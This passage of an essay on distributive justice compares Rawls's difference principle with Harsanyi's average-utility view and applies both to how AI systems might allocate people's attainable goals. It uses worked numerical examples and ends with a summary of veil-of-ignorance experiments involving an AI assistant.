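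Otsuka also asks whom the difference principle is supposed to benefit. Rawls uses "the least advantaged" to mean whoever comes last under a given arrangement, so they may be different people under different arrangements. Otsuka imagines a country that can specialize in information technology or in manufacturing. In the technology economy, the mechanics, who are good with their hands, earn least. In the manufacturing economy, the mathematicians do. The mechanics would earn $50,000 under the difference principle in the technology economy and $100,000 under restricted utility in the manufacturing economy, where the mathematicians would earn $40,000. The mechanics can fairly complain that the difference principle leaves them with half of what they might have had. The mathematicians could complain that restricted utility leaves them $35,000 below what they might have had, $60,000 behind the mechanics,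 and with less than anyone would earn under the difference principle. Otsuka thinks the mathematicians have the stronger complaint, but he reaches this conclusion by weighing the complaints against each other, not by looking only at the lowest income.

Designers of AI systems will face the same problem. A speech-operated system may leave deaf users with the fewest options, and a text-operated one may do the same to people who read with difficulty. If the lowest score is two bits either way, an objective that depends only on the lowest score rates the two designs equally. The designer has still decided who will be at the bottom, and she owes those people a reason other than the score.

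### Terms that people can check and keep

Rawls wants citizens to know which principles govern their institutions, know that the institutions satisfy them, and be able to learn why, a condition he calls publicity. He objects to utilitarianism partly because nobody could check the utility calculations. The information is hard to get, and people who stand to lose will doubt the sincerity of those doing the calculating.

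This consideration favours guaranteeing a minimum of power over maximizing the minimum. To check whether an AI system has kept everyone above a floor, an auditor needs only to measure what people can do now. To check whether it has raised the least powerful person as far as possible, she has to know how everyone would have fared under each policy the system rejected. Rawls makes the opposite charge against restricted utility, which he considers vague about both where the average is highest and where the minimum lies. The objective behind Policy B is open to both charges. But a designer can publish a floor and the list of goals used to measure it, which at least makes the guarantee clear, even if the reasons for that level remain open to dispute.

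Rawls uses an analogy, which he credits to Peter Murrell, about a doughnut company and its franchisees. The company could negotiate a separate contract with each franchisee and take a larger share whenever one prospered, or it could permanently set the same percentage for all of them and require only certain minimum standards. Rawls thinks the fixed terms are better even for the company, because continual adjustment would make the franchisees suspicious. An AI system that re-divided people's options whenever a different person became the worst off would be making the same kind of continual adjustment.

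Rawls's argument from stability is about whether people will go on supporting an arrangement after they find out where they stand in it. The more advantaged are the most likely to want to renegotiate, and he gives them three reasons not to. They have learned to see society as cooperation between equals; they know they already benefit from their talents and from institutions that let them use those talents; and they value the trust that results when nobody exploits a strong bargaining position. Under restricted utility, the less advantaged would instead have to accept less over their whole lives so that others could have more. That takes sympathy, which Rawls considers a weaker motive than the tendency to respond in kind to what others do for us.

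Responding in kind presupposes that people do things for each other. In Rawls's economy, a surgeon's higher pay draws out work that helps the poorest. When an AI system gives three people 128 goals and a fourth person two, the three may have done nothing for her that she could return. Under Policy C, the three would give up options because the system reassigned them, and she may have done nothing for them either. They might accept the loss out of a sense of justice, but Rawls's reason for expecting them to accept it, that they can see everyone contributing and gaining, would be missing. Rawls also observes that people in authority are the most tempted to break any principle of justice, and here they would include anyone who can edit the system's objective.

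Some critics suspect that stability depends on assumptions about risk. Rawls discusses a 1981 article in which R. Howe and J. Roemer treat the original position as a game. After the veil lifts, any group may withdraw and draw lots again for places among its own members. They find that nobody withdraws from the difference principle if people are extremely averse to risk, but if people go by the average, everyone with less than the mean income wants a new draw. Rawls answers that no group would want to withdraw if the principles already protected everyone's fundamental interests. His answer applies equally to a guaranteed minimum, provided it is high enough to protect those interests.

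The parties must also agree in good faith. Unlike a gambler, who can plan to recover her losses, they agree once and for all, so they must not accept terms they could not bear to keep. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. This argument rules out an objective like that of Policy A, under which a person might have to endorse a system that left her no choices. The argument is somewhat weaker if people can revise the objective later, because it depends on the agreement being final.

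### A billion dollars and a penny

Rawls raises an objection that applies especially strongly to power. Under the difference principle, whether the better-off may have another billion dollars can depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny by it. Rawls compares this to a familiar difficulty with the maximin rule. Suppose one option yields either 0 or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. Someone following the rule always chooses the second option, because 1/n is more than nothing. If n is 2, the choice is between 0 or 2 and ½ or 1, and caution seems sensible. If n is a million, the chooser gives up any chance of a million to be certain of a millionth.

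Such cases are easy to construct when power is measured by options. Suppose the least powerful person is sure of reaching two goals, and an AI system can give her a one-in-ten chance of reaching a third. The formula squares that chance and adds it to 2, giving 2.01, so her power rises from 1 bit to about 1.007 bits. A system that maximizes the minimum would make that change even if a thousand other people lost nearly all their options, provided that none of them ended up with less power than her.

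Rawls replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities. Social justice is not a matter of dividing arbitrary amounts of something "among given individuals", and no real good can be moved between people in every possible combination. He expects that in a competitive economy with open careers, high earnings will mostly cover the cost of training or meet the needs of organization, and that more education will gradually reduce these earnings. In such a society the better-off could not gain a billion while the worst-off gained a penny.

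An AI system that answers individual requests does what Rawls says the difference principle is not for. It can move a stock of options between known individuals in a great many combinations, and no competitive market prevents it from making the extreme trade. Rawls calls dividing a given collection of goods among definite individuals with known needs allocative justice, and he does not recommend the difference principle for it. When the people involved have not produced the goods together and have no prior claims on them, he thinks it natural to share by need, to divide equally, or even to aim for the greatest total satisfaction.

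Rawls's own approach is procedural. If the institutions are just and people follow the rules, the outcome is just, in the same way that the result of a series of fair bets is fair whoever ends up with the money. He says one advantage of this approach is that nobody has to keep track of particular people's changing positions. An objective that identifies the least powerful person again before every decision requires that tracking.

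A legislature could still apply Rawls's principle to the choice of rules. For a national benefits system, for example, it could compare several public rules and adopt the one that gives the least advantaged group the best lifetime prospects. The system would then apply that fixed rule, without comparing individuals in each decision or trying to maximize anyone's minimum.

Rawls's reply also has a consequence he may not have wanted. He says the parties choose principles in the light of general facts about society, and he accepts this so long as the facts are true. If the parties knew that an AI system could carry out extreme trades, they would have a reason to want a limit. On the same pages he criticizes utilitarians for depending on facts in this way when they answer the objection about slavery by saying that the calculations will never favour it. Rawls thinks the parties would do better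 to write their ideals directly into the principles. By that standard, a designer who is worried about the billion and the penny should write a limit into the objective, for instance a floor above which small gains to the lowest no longer outweigh everything else.

### The people in the middle

In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls argues that everybody benefits, in a sense, when the difference principle is satisfied. For the people between the best-off and the worst-off, he relies on "chain connection", the assumption that if an advantage for those at the top raises the prospects of those at the bottom, it also raises the prospects of everyone in the middle. If entrepreneurs' high earnings help unskilled workers, for instance, they help semi-skilled workers too. Rawls thinks this plausible in a society whose offices are open to all. He gives an example about authority, saying it is likely that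 if the powers of legislators and judges improve the situation of the less favoured, they improve that of citizens generally.

Arrow thought the assumption of chain connection clearly false, citing a government that cuts taxes for high earners and reduces welfare payments at the same time. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, reply that he misread it. Chain connection is a claim about what happens to the middle when the people at the bottom gain, and in Arrow's example the people at the bottom lose. Shenoy and Martin's reply answers his example, but not a case in which the top and the bottom both gain and the middle loses.

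Such cases are likely when the good being distributed is power. Suppose that three groups depend on a benefits office: the operators who run its AI system, the caseworkers, and the claimants. Under one setting they have 8, 7 and 2 bits. Under another, the system takes over the caseworkers' decisions and answers claimants more quickly, so the operators rise to 10 bits, the caseworkers fall to 3 and the claimants rise to 3. Maximizing the minimum favours the second setting. Maximizing the average favours the first if the groups are the same size, because the mean is about 5.7 bits under the first and 5.3 under the second.

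The first setting also has the smaller gap between top and bottom, six bits against seven. Shenoy and Martin prove that in a society of two groups, the difference principle always selects the efficient arrangement with the smallest gap. An arrangement is efficient if nobody can gain unless someone else loses. With three or more groups, their proof requires chain connection, and they show that without it the difference principle can select an arrangement with a larger gap. If the benefits office has only these two settings available, both are efficient, and the difference principle selects the one with the larger gap. Someone who values the principle because it seems the most equal of the sensible options would have to choose between a smaller gap and a higher minimum.

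When people share control over a single decision, chain connection cannot hold. If three people's shares add up to 100 per cent and both the largest and the smallest grow, the middle one must shrink. Shares of 50, 40 and 10 per cent might become 55, 30 and 15. Income is different because higher production may give everyone more.

Rawls does not make the difference principle depend on chain connection. He says that where chain connection fails, the better-off should not have a veto over benefits for the worst-off, and society should still raise the lowest position. But then he can no longer tell the caseworkers that the arrangement benefits them. His later argument from reciprocity does not solve this problem, because he simplifies it to two groups, which leaves out anyone in the middle.

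Rawls also assumes that any large gain for the better-off will affect the worst-off in some way, so ties at the bottom will hardly ever occur. This assumption fits power poorly, because an AI system can grant a rich user's request without changing anything for the poorest one. Ties may therefore be routine, and the designer would then need the lexicographical version of the difference principle, which Rawls thought unlikely to matter in practice.

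### How much is enough

In *Justice as Fairness* Rawls withdraws his suspicion that people who set a social minimum by intuition are unknowingly following the difference principle. He accepts Jeremy Waldron's 1986 argument that a minimum can instead be based on the needs people must meet to live a decent life. Restricted utility is therefore a genuine rival to the difference principle, and Rawls has to show that the minimum it offers is too low.

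He does so by distinguishing two ways people may respond when they find the terms of their society too hard to accept. They may become resentful and ready to take violent action, or they may withdraw into private life, cynical about principles they no longer regard as their own. Rawls grants that a minimum covering the needs of a decent life would prevent rebellion, but he doubts that it would prevent withdrawal. He argues that people who see themselves as free and equal members of a cooperating society will feel part of it only if the minimum is based on reciprocity and they can see how the greater advantages of others benefit them.

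This worry is serious for power. An AI system might always provide a person with food, shelter, transport and some choice of each, while other people use the same system to start businesses and influence elections. Her basic needs would be met, but she might well stop caring about public life. A floor that covered only basic needs would not help her, but it might if it also included an equal vote, access to positions of authority and the means to take part in public decisions.

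Raising the floor, however, is different from maximizing it. Rawls says people withdraw when the strains of commitment become excessive, which implies a threshold. If that threshold is above basic needs, a designer can set the floor there. To justify maximizing the floor, Rawls must also claim that people in the lowest position will withdraw unless the lowest share is as large as possible. He offers no evidence that people are this sensitive, and experiments can test whether people who choose principles together insist on the maximum. His wording is also tentative. He says that a minimum for basic needs "seems inadequate", and that citizens' minimum must have the right source "whatever it may provide" beyond those needs.

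Rawls even allows that guaranteeing the worst-off enough and giving them as much as possible may turn out to be much the same in practice. That is credible for income in the kind of economy he describes, where it is hard to raise the poorest much further without affecting production. An AI system that can move options freely between people has no such limit. The gap between giving the least powerful person enough and giving her the most possible may then be very large, and closing it would take options from everyone else.

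## Harsanyi's expected-utility reply

Harsanyi thought Rawls's parties were mistaken in refusing to estimate their chances of ending up in any particular place. If he is right that they should assume equal chances and choose the highest average utility, the least powerful person has no special standing behind the veil. But his conclusion concerns utility rather than power, and it can favour any of the three policies in the table, depending on how much people value power.

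### From equal chances to the average

Harsanyi distinguishes personal preferences between societies from moral judgements about them. A rich man who favours capitalism because he would be a minor official under socialism is expressing a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgement if he chose between the two systems without knowing his position in either. Harsanyi's equiprobability assumption, that the chooser has an equal chance of occupying any position, turns this choice into an expected-utility calculation.

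In a society of n members with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the chooser has a 1/n chance of getting each member's utility, so her expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, the society's average utility. If she maximizes expected utility, she will prefer whichever society has the higher average. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, adds that for a fixed population, maximizing the average is the same as maximizing the sum. He found the argument in a 1945 paper by the economist William Vickrey, eight years before Harsanyi first published it.

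Utility here is a technical measure that economists infer from the gambles a person would accept. If someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, Harsanyi infers that the $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as the $5. Rawls objected that such numbers only reveal a taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they measure how important a person's goals are to her, and that her willingness to take risks for something is evidence of how much she wants it. On this view, a person's utilities already reflect her caution. Arrow therefore thinks Rawls was wrong to say that the average-utility principle assumes people are indifferent to risk.

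The derivation also requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi asks the chooser to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. To judge a dormitory menu with a lot of fish, for instance, she should consider whether the students like fish, not whether she does. He admits such comparisons are often wrong, but says everyone makes them, for example when deciding which friend needs help most. A designer who counts attainable goals avoids these comparisons, but she gives up any direct measure of what the goals are worth to the people who can attain them.

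### Two jobs and one dose

Harsanyi tests the maximin rule on a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in the city. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but to take it she must fly there the next day, and the plane might crash. If she follows maximin, she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the Chicago job. Suppose she values death at 0, the New York job at 90 and the Chicago job at 100. To maximize expected utility, she should fly if the chance of a crash is below one in ten, and the real chance is far lower. By the same reasoning, a person who followed maximin could never cross a street or get married.

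Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday choices, so this example does not refute him. Harsanyi's medical example is aimed at the difference principle. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that under the difference principle the dose should go to the cancer patient because he is worse off, whereas by common sense and utilitarianism it should go to the patient it would help more.

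We can restate the case in terms of power. Suppose an AI system can give one person a month of intensive help. The first candidate can attain two goals, and her severe illness means the help would raise that only to three. The second can attain four goals, and the help would raise that to 256. The first would gain about 0.6 bits of power and the second six. A system that maximizes the minimum power helps the first person, and it would make the same choice again next month because she would still be the least powerful.

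A floor of one bit avoids this problem because the first person already has that much. The problem remains with a floor of two bits, because no amount of help can get her to that level and a system that kept trying would use all its resources on her. So a guaranteed minimum needs either a level everyone can reach or a limit on the resources the system uses trying to reach it.

Harsanyi's preferred answer would always direct help to where it does the most good, so it would repeatedly pass over people whose needs take more resources to meet. Being passed over for a lifetime is much worse than missing one dose of antibiotic. Sen objected to utilitarianism on behalf of disabled people partly because it passes them over in this way.

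In reply to Harsanyi's example, Rawls said that the principle was never meant for a doctor's decisions about patients: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He pointed out that a country must also decide whether its hospitals should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly sick, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He also asked how many people a situation must involve before the moral principles change.

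Harsanyi is right that the scale of a case makes no difference. But Rawls's least advantaged are the people with the smallest lifetime shares of primary goods, and someone with cancer may have had a large share. Harsanyi's cancer example therefore partly misses Rawls's principle. It is a much better objection to an AI objective that ranks individuals by what they can currently do, because that ranking puts the sickest people at the bottom.

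### The odds implied by a choice

Harsanyi also denies that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you are offered a free choice between a bet that pays $100 if candidate X wins an election and one that pays $100 if X loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you choose the first, you act as if X's chance of winning were at least one half, and if you choose the second, as if it were at most one half. In the same way, he argues, someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, even if she never thinks about probabilities. He sees no justification for giving the lowest place in society such a high probability.

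The four-person example shows how high it must be. Let p be the chance of being the first person, who has the least power under every policy, and suppose for now that each bit is worth the same. The expected number of bits is then 8 − 8p under Policy A, 7 − 6p under B and 4 − 2p under C.

| Chance of being the least powerful | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (equal chances) | 6.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A |
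| 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | C |

A is best if p is below 1/2, B is best between 1/2 and 3/4, and C is best only above 3/4. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people has a 1/4 chance of being the first, so if she chooses C, she is acting as if that chance were at least three times as high. If the society had a million people, and everyone but the first were in the position of the other three, her chance of being the first would be one in a million, but the thresholds would still be 1/2 and 3/4.

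Averaging also gives a bad result in an extreme case. Suppose a million people each have eight bits, and a system could give 999,999 of them an extra thousandth of a bit by taking all eight from the remaining person. The others would gain about 1,000 bits in total, so averaging favors the trade, even though hardly anyone would notice the gain and she would be left with no choices. Maximizing the minimum rules out this trade, but so does guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

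Rawls thought people could justify a cautious choice to their descendants more easily than one based on equal probabilities. Harsanyi thought the reverse. He said that if the original position had really taken place, everyone except the worst-off person could complain that her ancestor had given that person's interests undue priority. Three people in the table could make this complaint about Policy C, but the number of people complaining doesn't show whose complaint is stronger.

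### What a bit of power is worth

These thresholds all assume that the eighth bit is worth as much as the first. Harsanyi would instead average the value people place on their power, which need not grow in proportion to the number of bits. The table below gives the average under equal chances for four assumptions about how that value grows.

| Value of power to each person | A | B | C | Best policy |
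|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of attainable goals | 192.25 | 96.5 | 13 | A |
| The number of bits | 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | A |
| The square root of the number of bits | 2.12 | 2.23 | 1.85 | B |
| One unit per bit up to four bits, nothing beyond | 3 | 3.25 | 3.5 | C |

In general, someone who averages value prefers B to A if the first bit is worth more than three times the eighth. She prefers C to B if the second bit is worth more than three times the fifth, sixth and seventh bits combined. If each bit is worth the same up to some level and nothing beyond it, C is best when that level is from one bit to 4⅓ bits (about 20 goals), B when it is between 4⅓ and 7⅓ bits (about 161 goals), and A when it is higher.

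A designer who accepts the equiprobability argument still can't choose a policy until she finds out how the value of power changes as people get more of it, for example by asking people what risk of losing all their options they would accept for a chance of having many more. If the value rises steeply at first and levels off at a moderate amount of power, she will often do roughly what a guaranteed minimum requires. But she wouldn't treat the minimum as absolute, since a large enough gain for enough other people would justify pushing someone below it.

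### Maximin as unlimited caution

Arrow showed how far this flattening would have to go to produce maximin. If U is any number that is higher for people who are better off, then −U⁻ᵃ, with a greater than zero, ranks people in the same order and could equally well be their utility. The larger a is, the faster the value of further gains falls and the more cautious the person is about risk. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone will then rank societies by the sum of everyone's −U⁻ᵃ. Arrow rewrites this as (ΣU⁻ᵃ)^(−1/a), which gives the same ranking and approaches the lowest U in the society as a grows without limit. Maximin is therefore the limit of average utilitarianism as people's aversion to risk becomes infinite.

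If U is the number of attainable goals, Policy A is best in the four-person example when a is below about 0.23, Policy B when a is between about 0.23 and 0.83, and Policy C when a is higher. When a is close to zero, the ranking is almost the same as ranking by average bits. The inequality aversion parameter ξ in Heitzig and Potham's AI objective plays a similar role to a.

A fairly modest a is thus enough for C in this example, but maximizing the minimum in every case takes much more. In the earlier case, an AI system raises a person's power from two goals to a score of 2.01 by giving her a one-in-ten chance of a third. Suppose this also makes other people fall from 256 goals to four. If a is 1, the system should refuse even if only one person would lose. If a is 10, it should refuse if at least 50 people would lose, and if a is 20, at least about 100,000. For any finite a, the system should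 refuse if enough people would lose. Only someone with unlimited aversion to risk would make the trade however many people would lose, and hardly anyone who drives a car is that averse to risk.

Arrow doubted that the two rules differed much in practice, and said that maximin would have unacceptable consequences if they did. His example was medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that impoverishes everyone else. Harsanyi agreed that this would follow, but thought the two rules did differ in some important cases.

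### Declining to use probabilities

Rawls agrees that someone who assigns probabilities in complete ignorance should make them equal, but he objects to assigning any without evidence. Harsanyi answers that a person who satisfies a few requirements of rationality will act as if she had probabilities, whether or not she thinks of them. These requirements include preferring A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C, and preferring the more valuable of two prizes when the chance of winning is the same.

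Even if Rawls is right to do without probabilities, maximin does not follow. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, lists four rules for choosing in complete ignorance. Harsanyi treats all possibilities as equally likely, and Rawls uses maximin. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed instead minimizing one's greatest possible regret. In the table, someone who chose A and turned out to be the first person would regret missing the two bits she would have had under C. Someone who chose C and turned out to be one of the other three would miss four bits. With B, the most anyone can miss is one bit, so Savage's rule selects B.

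The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking options by a weighted average of their best and worst results. If the best result gets weight h, A scores 8h, B scores 1 + 6h and C scores 2 + 2h. C wins if h is below 1/4, B if h is between 1/4 and 1/2, and A if h is above 1/2. So a person who uses no probabilities can still choose any of the three policies, depending on how pessimistic she is.

Under Savage's rule, adding an option can change how a person ranks the existing ones. Savage accepted this defect as a consequence of compromise. He imagined a banquet committee that was about to order chicken rather than duck, but switched to duck when it learned that goose was also available. Peres argues that maximin is easier to compute and agree on than the alternatives, and that it suits the caution people expect from anyone who decides on behalf of others. This is an argument for simplicity, and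 a published floor is simple too. Maximin does have one practical advantage over a floor, because nobody has to negotiate the level.

Rawls and Harsanyi may disagree more about the purpose of the veil of ignorance than about how to make decisions. Harsanyi says his equiprobability assumption can be read as the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same initial weight. Rawls adds the ideal that nobody may gamble with the liberties of the person she represents. If their views rest on different moral ideals, no theorem about rational choice can settle which one to accept. An AI system's designer would have to decide whether it should only count everyone equally or also refuse to risk anyone's basic options, and refusing that risk would already guarantee everyone a minimum.

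### Losses that no odds can outweigh

Harsanyi's argument assumes that preferences are continuous. Suppose a person prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one and a mediocre one to a terrible one. If her preferences are continuous, she would give up a certain mediocre outcome for a gamble between the good and terrible ones, provided the chance of the terrible one was small enough. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, thinks Rawls's most natural reply is to reject this assumption and say that some outcomes are so bad that no gain is worth any risk of them.

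However, people seem to accept such risks all the time, for example when they take a painkiller. Daskal grants that the risk of ruining a life's project, such as becoming a philosopher or a trombone player, would deter him from treating a headache, but only if it were large enough. He concludes that giving up continuity fails as a defence of the difference principle, though it might support part of Rawls's first principle, which protects basic liberties.

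The four-person example gives a reason to think he is right. Suppose no gain could make up for having no choices at all. Someone behind the veil would then reject A, which carries a 1/4 chance of that outcome, while B and C carry none. Because B and C are equally safe, she would choose B for its higher average. She would choose C only if the intolerable level lay above one bit. Maximizing the minimum would be justified in general only if that level rose every time someone found a way to raise the minimum.

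Kurtulmus's *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance* supports Rawls by arguing that continuity fails somewhere among the possible outcomes, but that our language for comparing lives is too vague for anyone to say exactly where. People behind the veil would therefore be uncertain even if they knew that they had equal chances. In the table, a person who isn't sure whether one bit is tolerable has a reason to choose C. This is a good argument for setting the minimum above the level that seems just bearable, but the safety margin only has to cover the range in which the boundary might plausibly lie.

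### Extra weight for the lower places

Some rules between averaging and maximin count every place but give more weight to the worse ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed one for decisions under risk and then applied it to society. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), she considers someone who has a dull but secure job worth four units of utility and could instead join a risky start-up. The start-up would give her one unit with probability 0.2, four with probability 0.5, six with probability 0.29 and seven with probability 0.01, for an expected value of 4.01. Someone who maximizes expected utility would narrowly prefer the start-up.

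Buchak describes the same gamble as a guaranteed minimum with possible improvements. The person is sure of one unit, has an 80 per cent chance of at least three more, a 30 per cent chance of two beyond that, and a 1 per cent chance of a final one. An expected-utility maximizer weights each improvement by its probability. A cautious person might instead weight it by the square of its probability. She would then value the gamble at 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.0001, or about 3.1, and keep her secure job. Buchak thinks this can be perfectly rational. Maximin is the extreme case, which gives no weight to improvements that are less than certain.

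Policy A guarantees zero bits and adds a 3/4 chance of eight. If people square that probability, giving 9/16, and each bit is worth the same, A scores 8 × 9/16 = 4.5, B scores 1 + 6 × 9/16 = 4.375 and C scores 2 + 2 × 9/16 = 3.125, so A is narrowly ahead. B scores highest once the exponent passes about 2.4, and C does once it passes about 4.8. But if the value of power is the square root of the number of bits, squaring is enough to put B clearly ahead, with about 1.93 against 1.59 for A and 1.74 for C.

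Buchak asks what people may do when they choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, rather than prescribing a particular function. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much more painful, while ice would help a pulled muscle a little and do nothing for a spasm. She thinks you should use ice even if you would choose heat for yourself, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In general, she thinks you should assume the most cautious attitude to risk that is reasonable. This excludes maximin, because she considers it consistent but unreasonable never to drive for fear of an accident.

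Behind the veil, this principle gives the worse-off extra weight without ignoring anyone else. Buchak says the better-off can accept giving up 20 units so that the worse-off gain ten, but perhaps not giving up 2,000. Under Policy C, the other three people give up nine bits so that the first can gain one, while under B they give up three. Her reasoning favours B over C unless the most cautious reasonable attitude is very cautious, but it doesn't clearly favour B over A.

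This rule gives little help to a lone person at the bottom of a large society. With squaring, her interests never get more than twice an equal share of the weight. If one person in a hundred has no choices, her place counts for about 2 per cent of the total, while a quarter of the population in the same position would count for about 44 per cent. Buchak's approach therefore does more for a disadvantaged group than for a single person, so a designer who wants to protect each individual would still need a separate floor.

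The method also has trouble when a policy's effects are uncertain. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that Buchak's appeal to the veil then leads to choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational people, and to others that are sure to produce a worse distribution. AI systems can rarely predict exactly what their actions will do, so a designer would have to address this problem before adopting the rule.

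### Odds that nobody knows

Many people also dislike not knowing the odds. Peres describes an experiment with two urns, one containing 51 red balls and 49 white ones, and the other containing 100 red and white balls in an unknown mixture. Many subjects prefer to draw from the known urn when red wins a prize, and also when white does. If they were using probabilities, the first choice would mean that they thought the unknown urn contained more than 49 white balls, and the second that it contained fewer. No single probability fits both choices, which is a problem for Harsanyi's claim that people cannot help acting as if they had one. He could answer that these choices are irrational, since his claim is about rational choosers.

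Economists call this dislike ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that it is a reasonable form of caution, and that if Buchak is right about choosing for strangers, the parties should have it too. In his theory, one multiplies the utility of being in each group by the chance of belonging to it and adds up the results, but the utility of being in a group can depend on how everyone else fares. Being well off may be worth less in a society where half the people are badly off than in one where everyone is well off. Stefánsson interprets this as a form of egalitarianism and shows that ambiguity-averse parties would choose neither ordinary utilitarianism nor a view that simply gives more weight to people at lower absolute levels of welfare.

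His theory doesn't specify how much inequality matters, so it doesn't select a policy. Suppose, for illustration, that we subtract from the average number of bits a fraction d of the gap between the most and least powerful. A then scores 6 − 8d, B scores 5.5 − 6d and C scores 3.5 − 2d. A is best if d is below 1/4, B if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and C if it is higher. Stefánsson himself suggests one could conclude that the veil of ignorance can't settle the debate, because the answer depends on subtle modelling choices.

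Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, extend Rawls's criterion using a different approach to ambiguity, the min-of-means rule. The chooser considers a range of possible probabilities, works out each option's average result under each of them, and judges the option by its lowest average. If she thinks her chance of being the least powerful person could be anything from 0.25 to 0.6, she will choose B, because it has the highest average at 0.6. If the range extends to 0.9, she will choose C. Maximin corresponds to a range that extends to certainty that she will be the least powerful. A chooser who knows that her chances are equal has only one set of probabilities to consider, so she will choose the option with the highest average.

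### When maximin is in nobody's interest

The case against the difference principle may not depend on the odds of being a particular person. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that parties without these probabilities would still reject the principle, because in some cases adopting it is clearly in nobody's individual interest.

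Suppose an AI system can either give two people two bits each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets eight bits and which gets one. If it judges the options by the lowest result after the toss, it will choose two bits each. But the toss gives each person an even chance of eight bits or one, so not knowing which person she is makes no difference. If both people value every bit equally, each expects 4.5 bits from the toss and would prefer it to a guaranteed two.

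An AI system that makes many small allocations could face this problem every day. Suppose it drew lots each morning for the four places in Policy A. Over a year, everyone would average six bits a day, with no choices on about a quarter of the days. With the same lottery under Policy C, everyone would average 3.5. A system that tried to raise each day's lowest score would choose C, even if a year of A suited all four people better. They might still reasonably reject A if a day without choices could do lasting harm. Rawls judges people's prospects over a complete life, which avoids this version of the problem.

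Defenders of Rawls dispute Gustafsson's conclusion. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a group. *On Choosing the Difference Principle Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2021) answers that his few contrived examples, which cover people's prospects as well as their outcomes, do not show that the parties would reject the principle. The first reply has some force when a permanent loss falls on one person, because she can't recover it from the others' gains. It has much less when people take turns being worst off. Gustafsson's examples are not especially contrived for a system that allocates things by lot or by rota.

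### A working rule for taxes

Harsanyi rejected maximin as a basic principle but recommended it as an approximation. He says it is useful in studying income tax because researchers can apply it without detailed comparisons of people's utility and without knowing exactly how the value of money falls as people get richer. If a study based on maximin finds that the highest earners should pay a marginal rate of 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that the right rate is no higher than that, and presumably a little lower.

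A designer who doesn't know how the value of additional power diminishes could use maximin in the same way. Policy C takes as much from the other three as concern for the least powerful person could justify, since taking more would not help her. The approximation works for taxes because, as Arrow explains, the more able work less when rates are very high, and beyond some point the state collects less money for the poor. An AI system that reassigns options directly may never reach that point. For power, then, the maximized minimum may be a usable upper limit but a poor estimate of what Harsanyi's principle would recommend.

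## What people choose in experiments

Rawls and Harsanyi each predicted what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Psychologists and economists have since put thousands of volunteers in roughly that position. Nearly all of the volunteers shared out money, medical care or discomfort, not power, so the results apply to Policies A, B and C only by analogy.

### An AI assistant and four fields

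Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, came closest to the choice an AI designer faces. They recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a short test of the instructions. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse. An AI assistant helped the group, and more trees meant a larger bonus, up to £1.50. (The other three members were computer bots, though in all but one study the researchers said they were people.)

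The participant chose which principle the assistant would follow. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working mostly in the dense fields, or help the players who were "most disadvantaged" when the round began. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and the others chose behind a veil of ignorance. A participant with an equal chance of getting each field would expect more trees under the maximizing principle, so she would choose it if she cared only about her own average bonus.

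*How can we build human values into AI* (Gabriel and McKee 2023), by two members of the team, includes a chart in which almost three quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged. The accompanying text describes the bar for informed participants as about half as tall, but also puts it at almost a quarter, and these can't both be right. The team's paper gives an odds ratio of 9.3 for the first study, meaning that the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged about ninefold. If the chart shows that study, odds of three to one behind the veil imply odds of about one to three without it, or 24 per cent of participants. That fits the lower figure, although the calculation is rough because the researchers' model also adjusts for position.

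| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with charts and written descriptions | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat with a plan registered in advance | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants steered a figure through a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No reliable difference |

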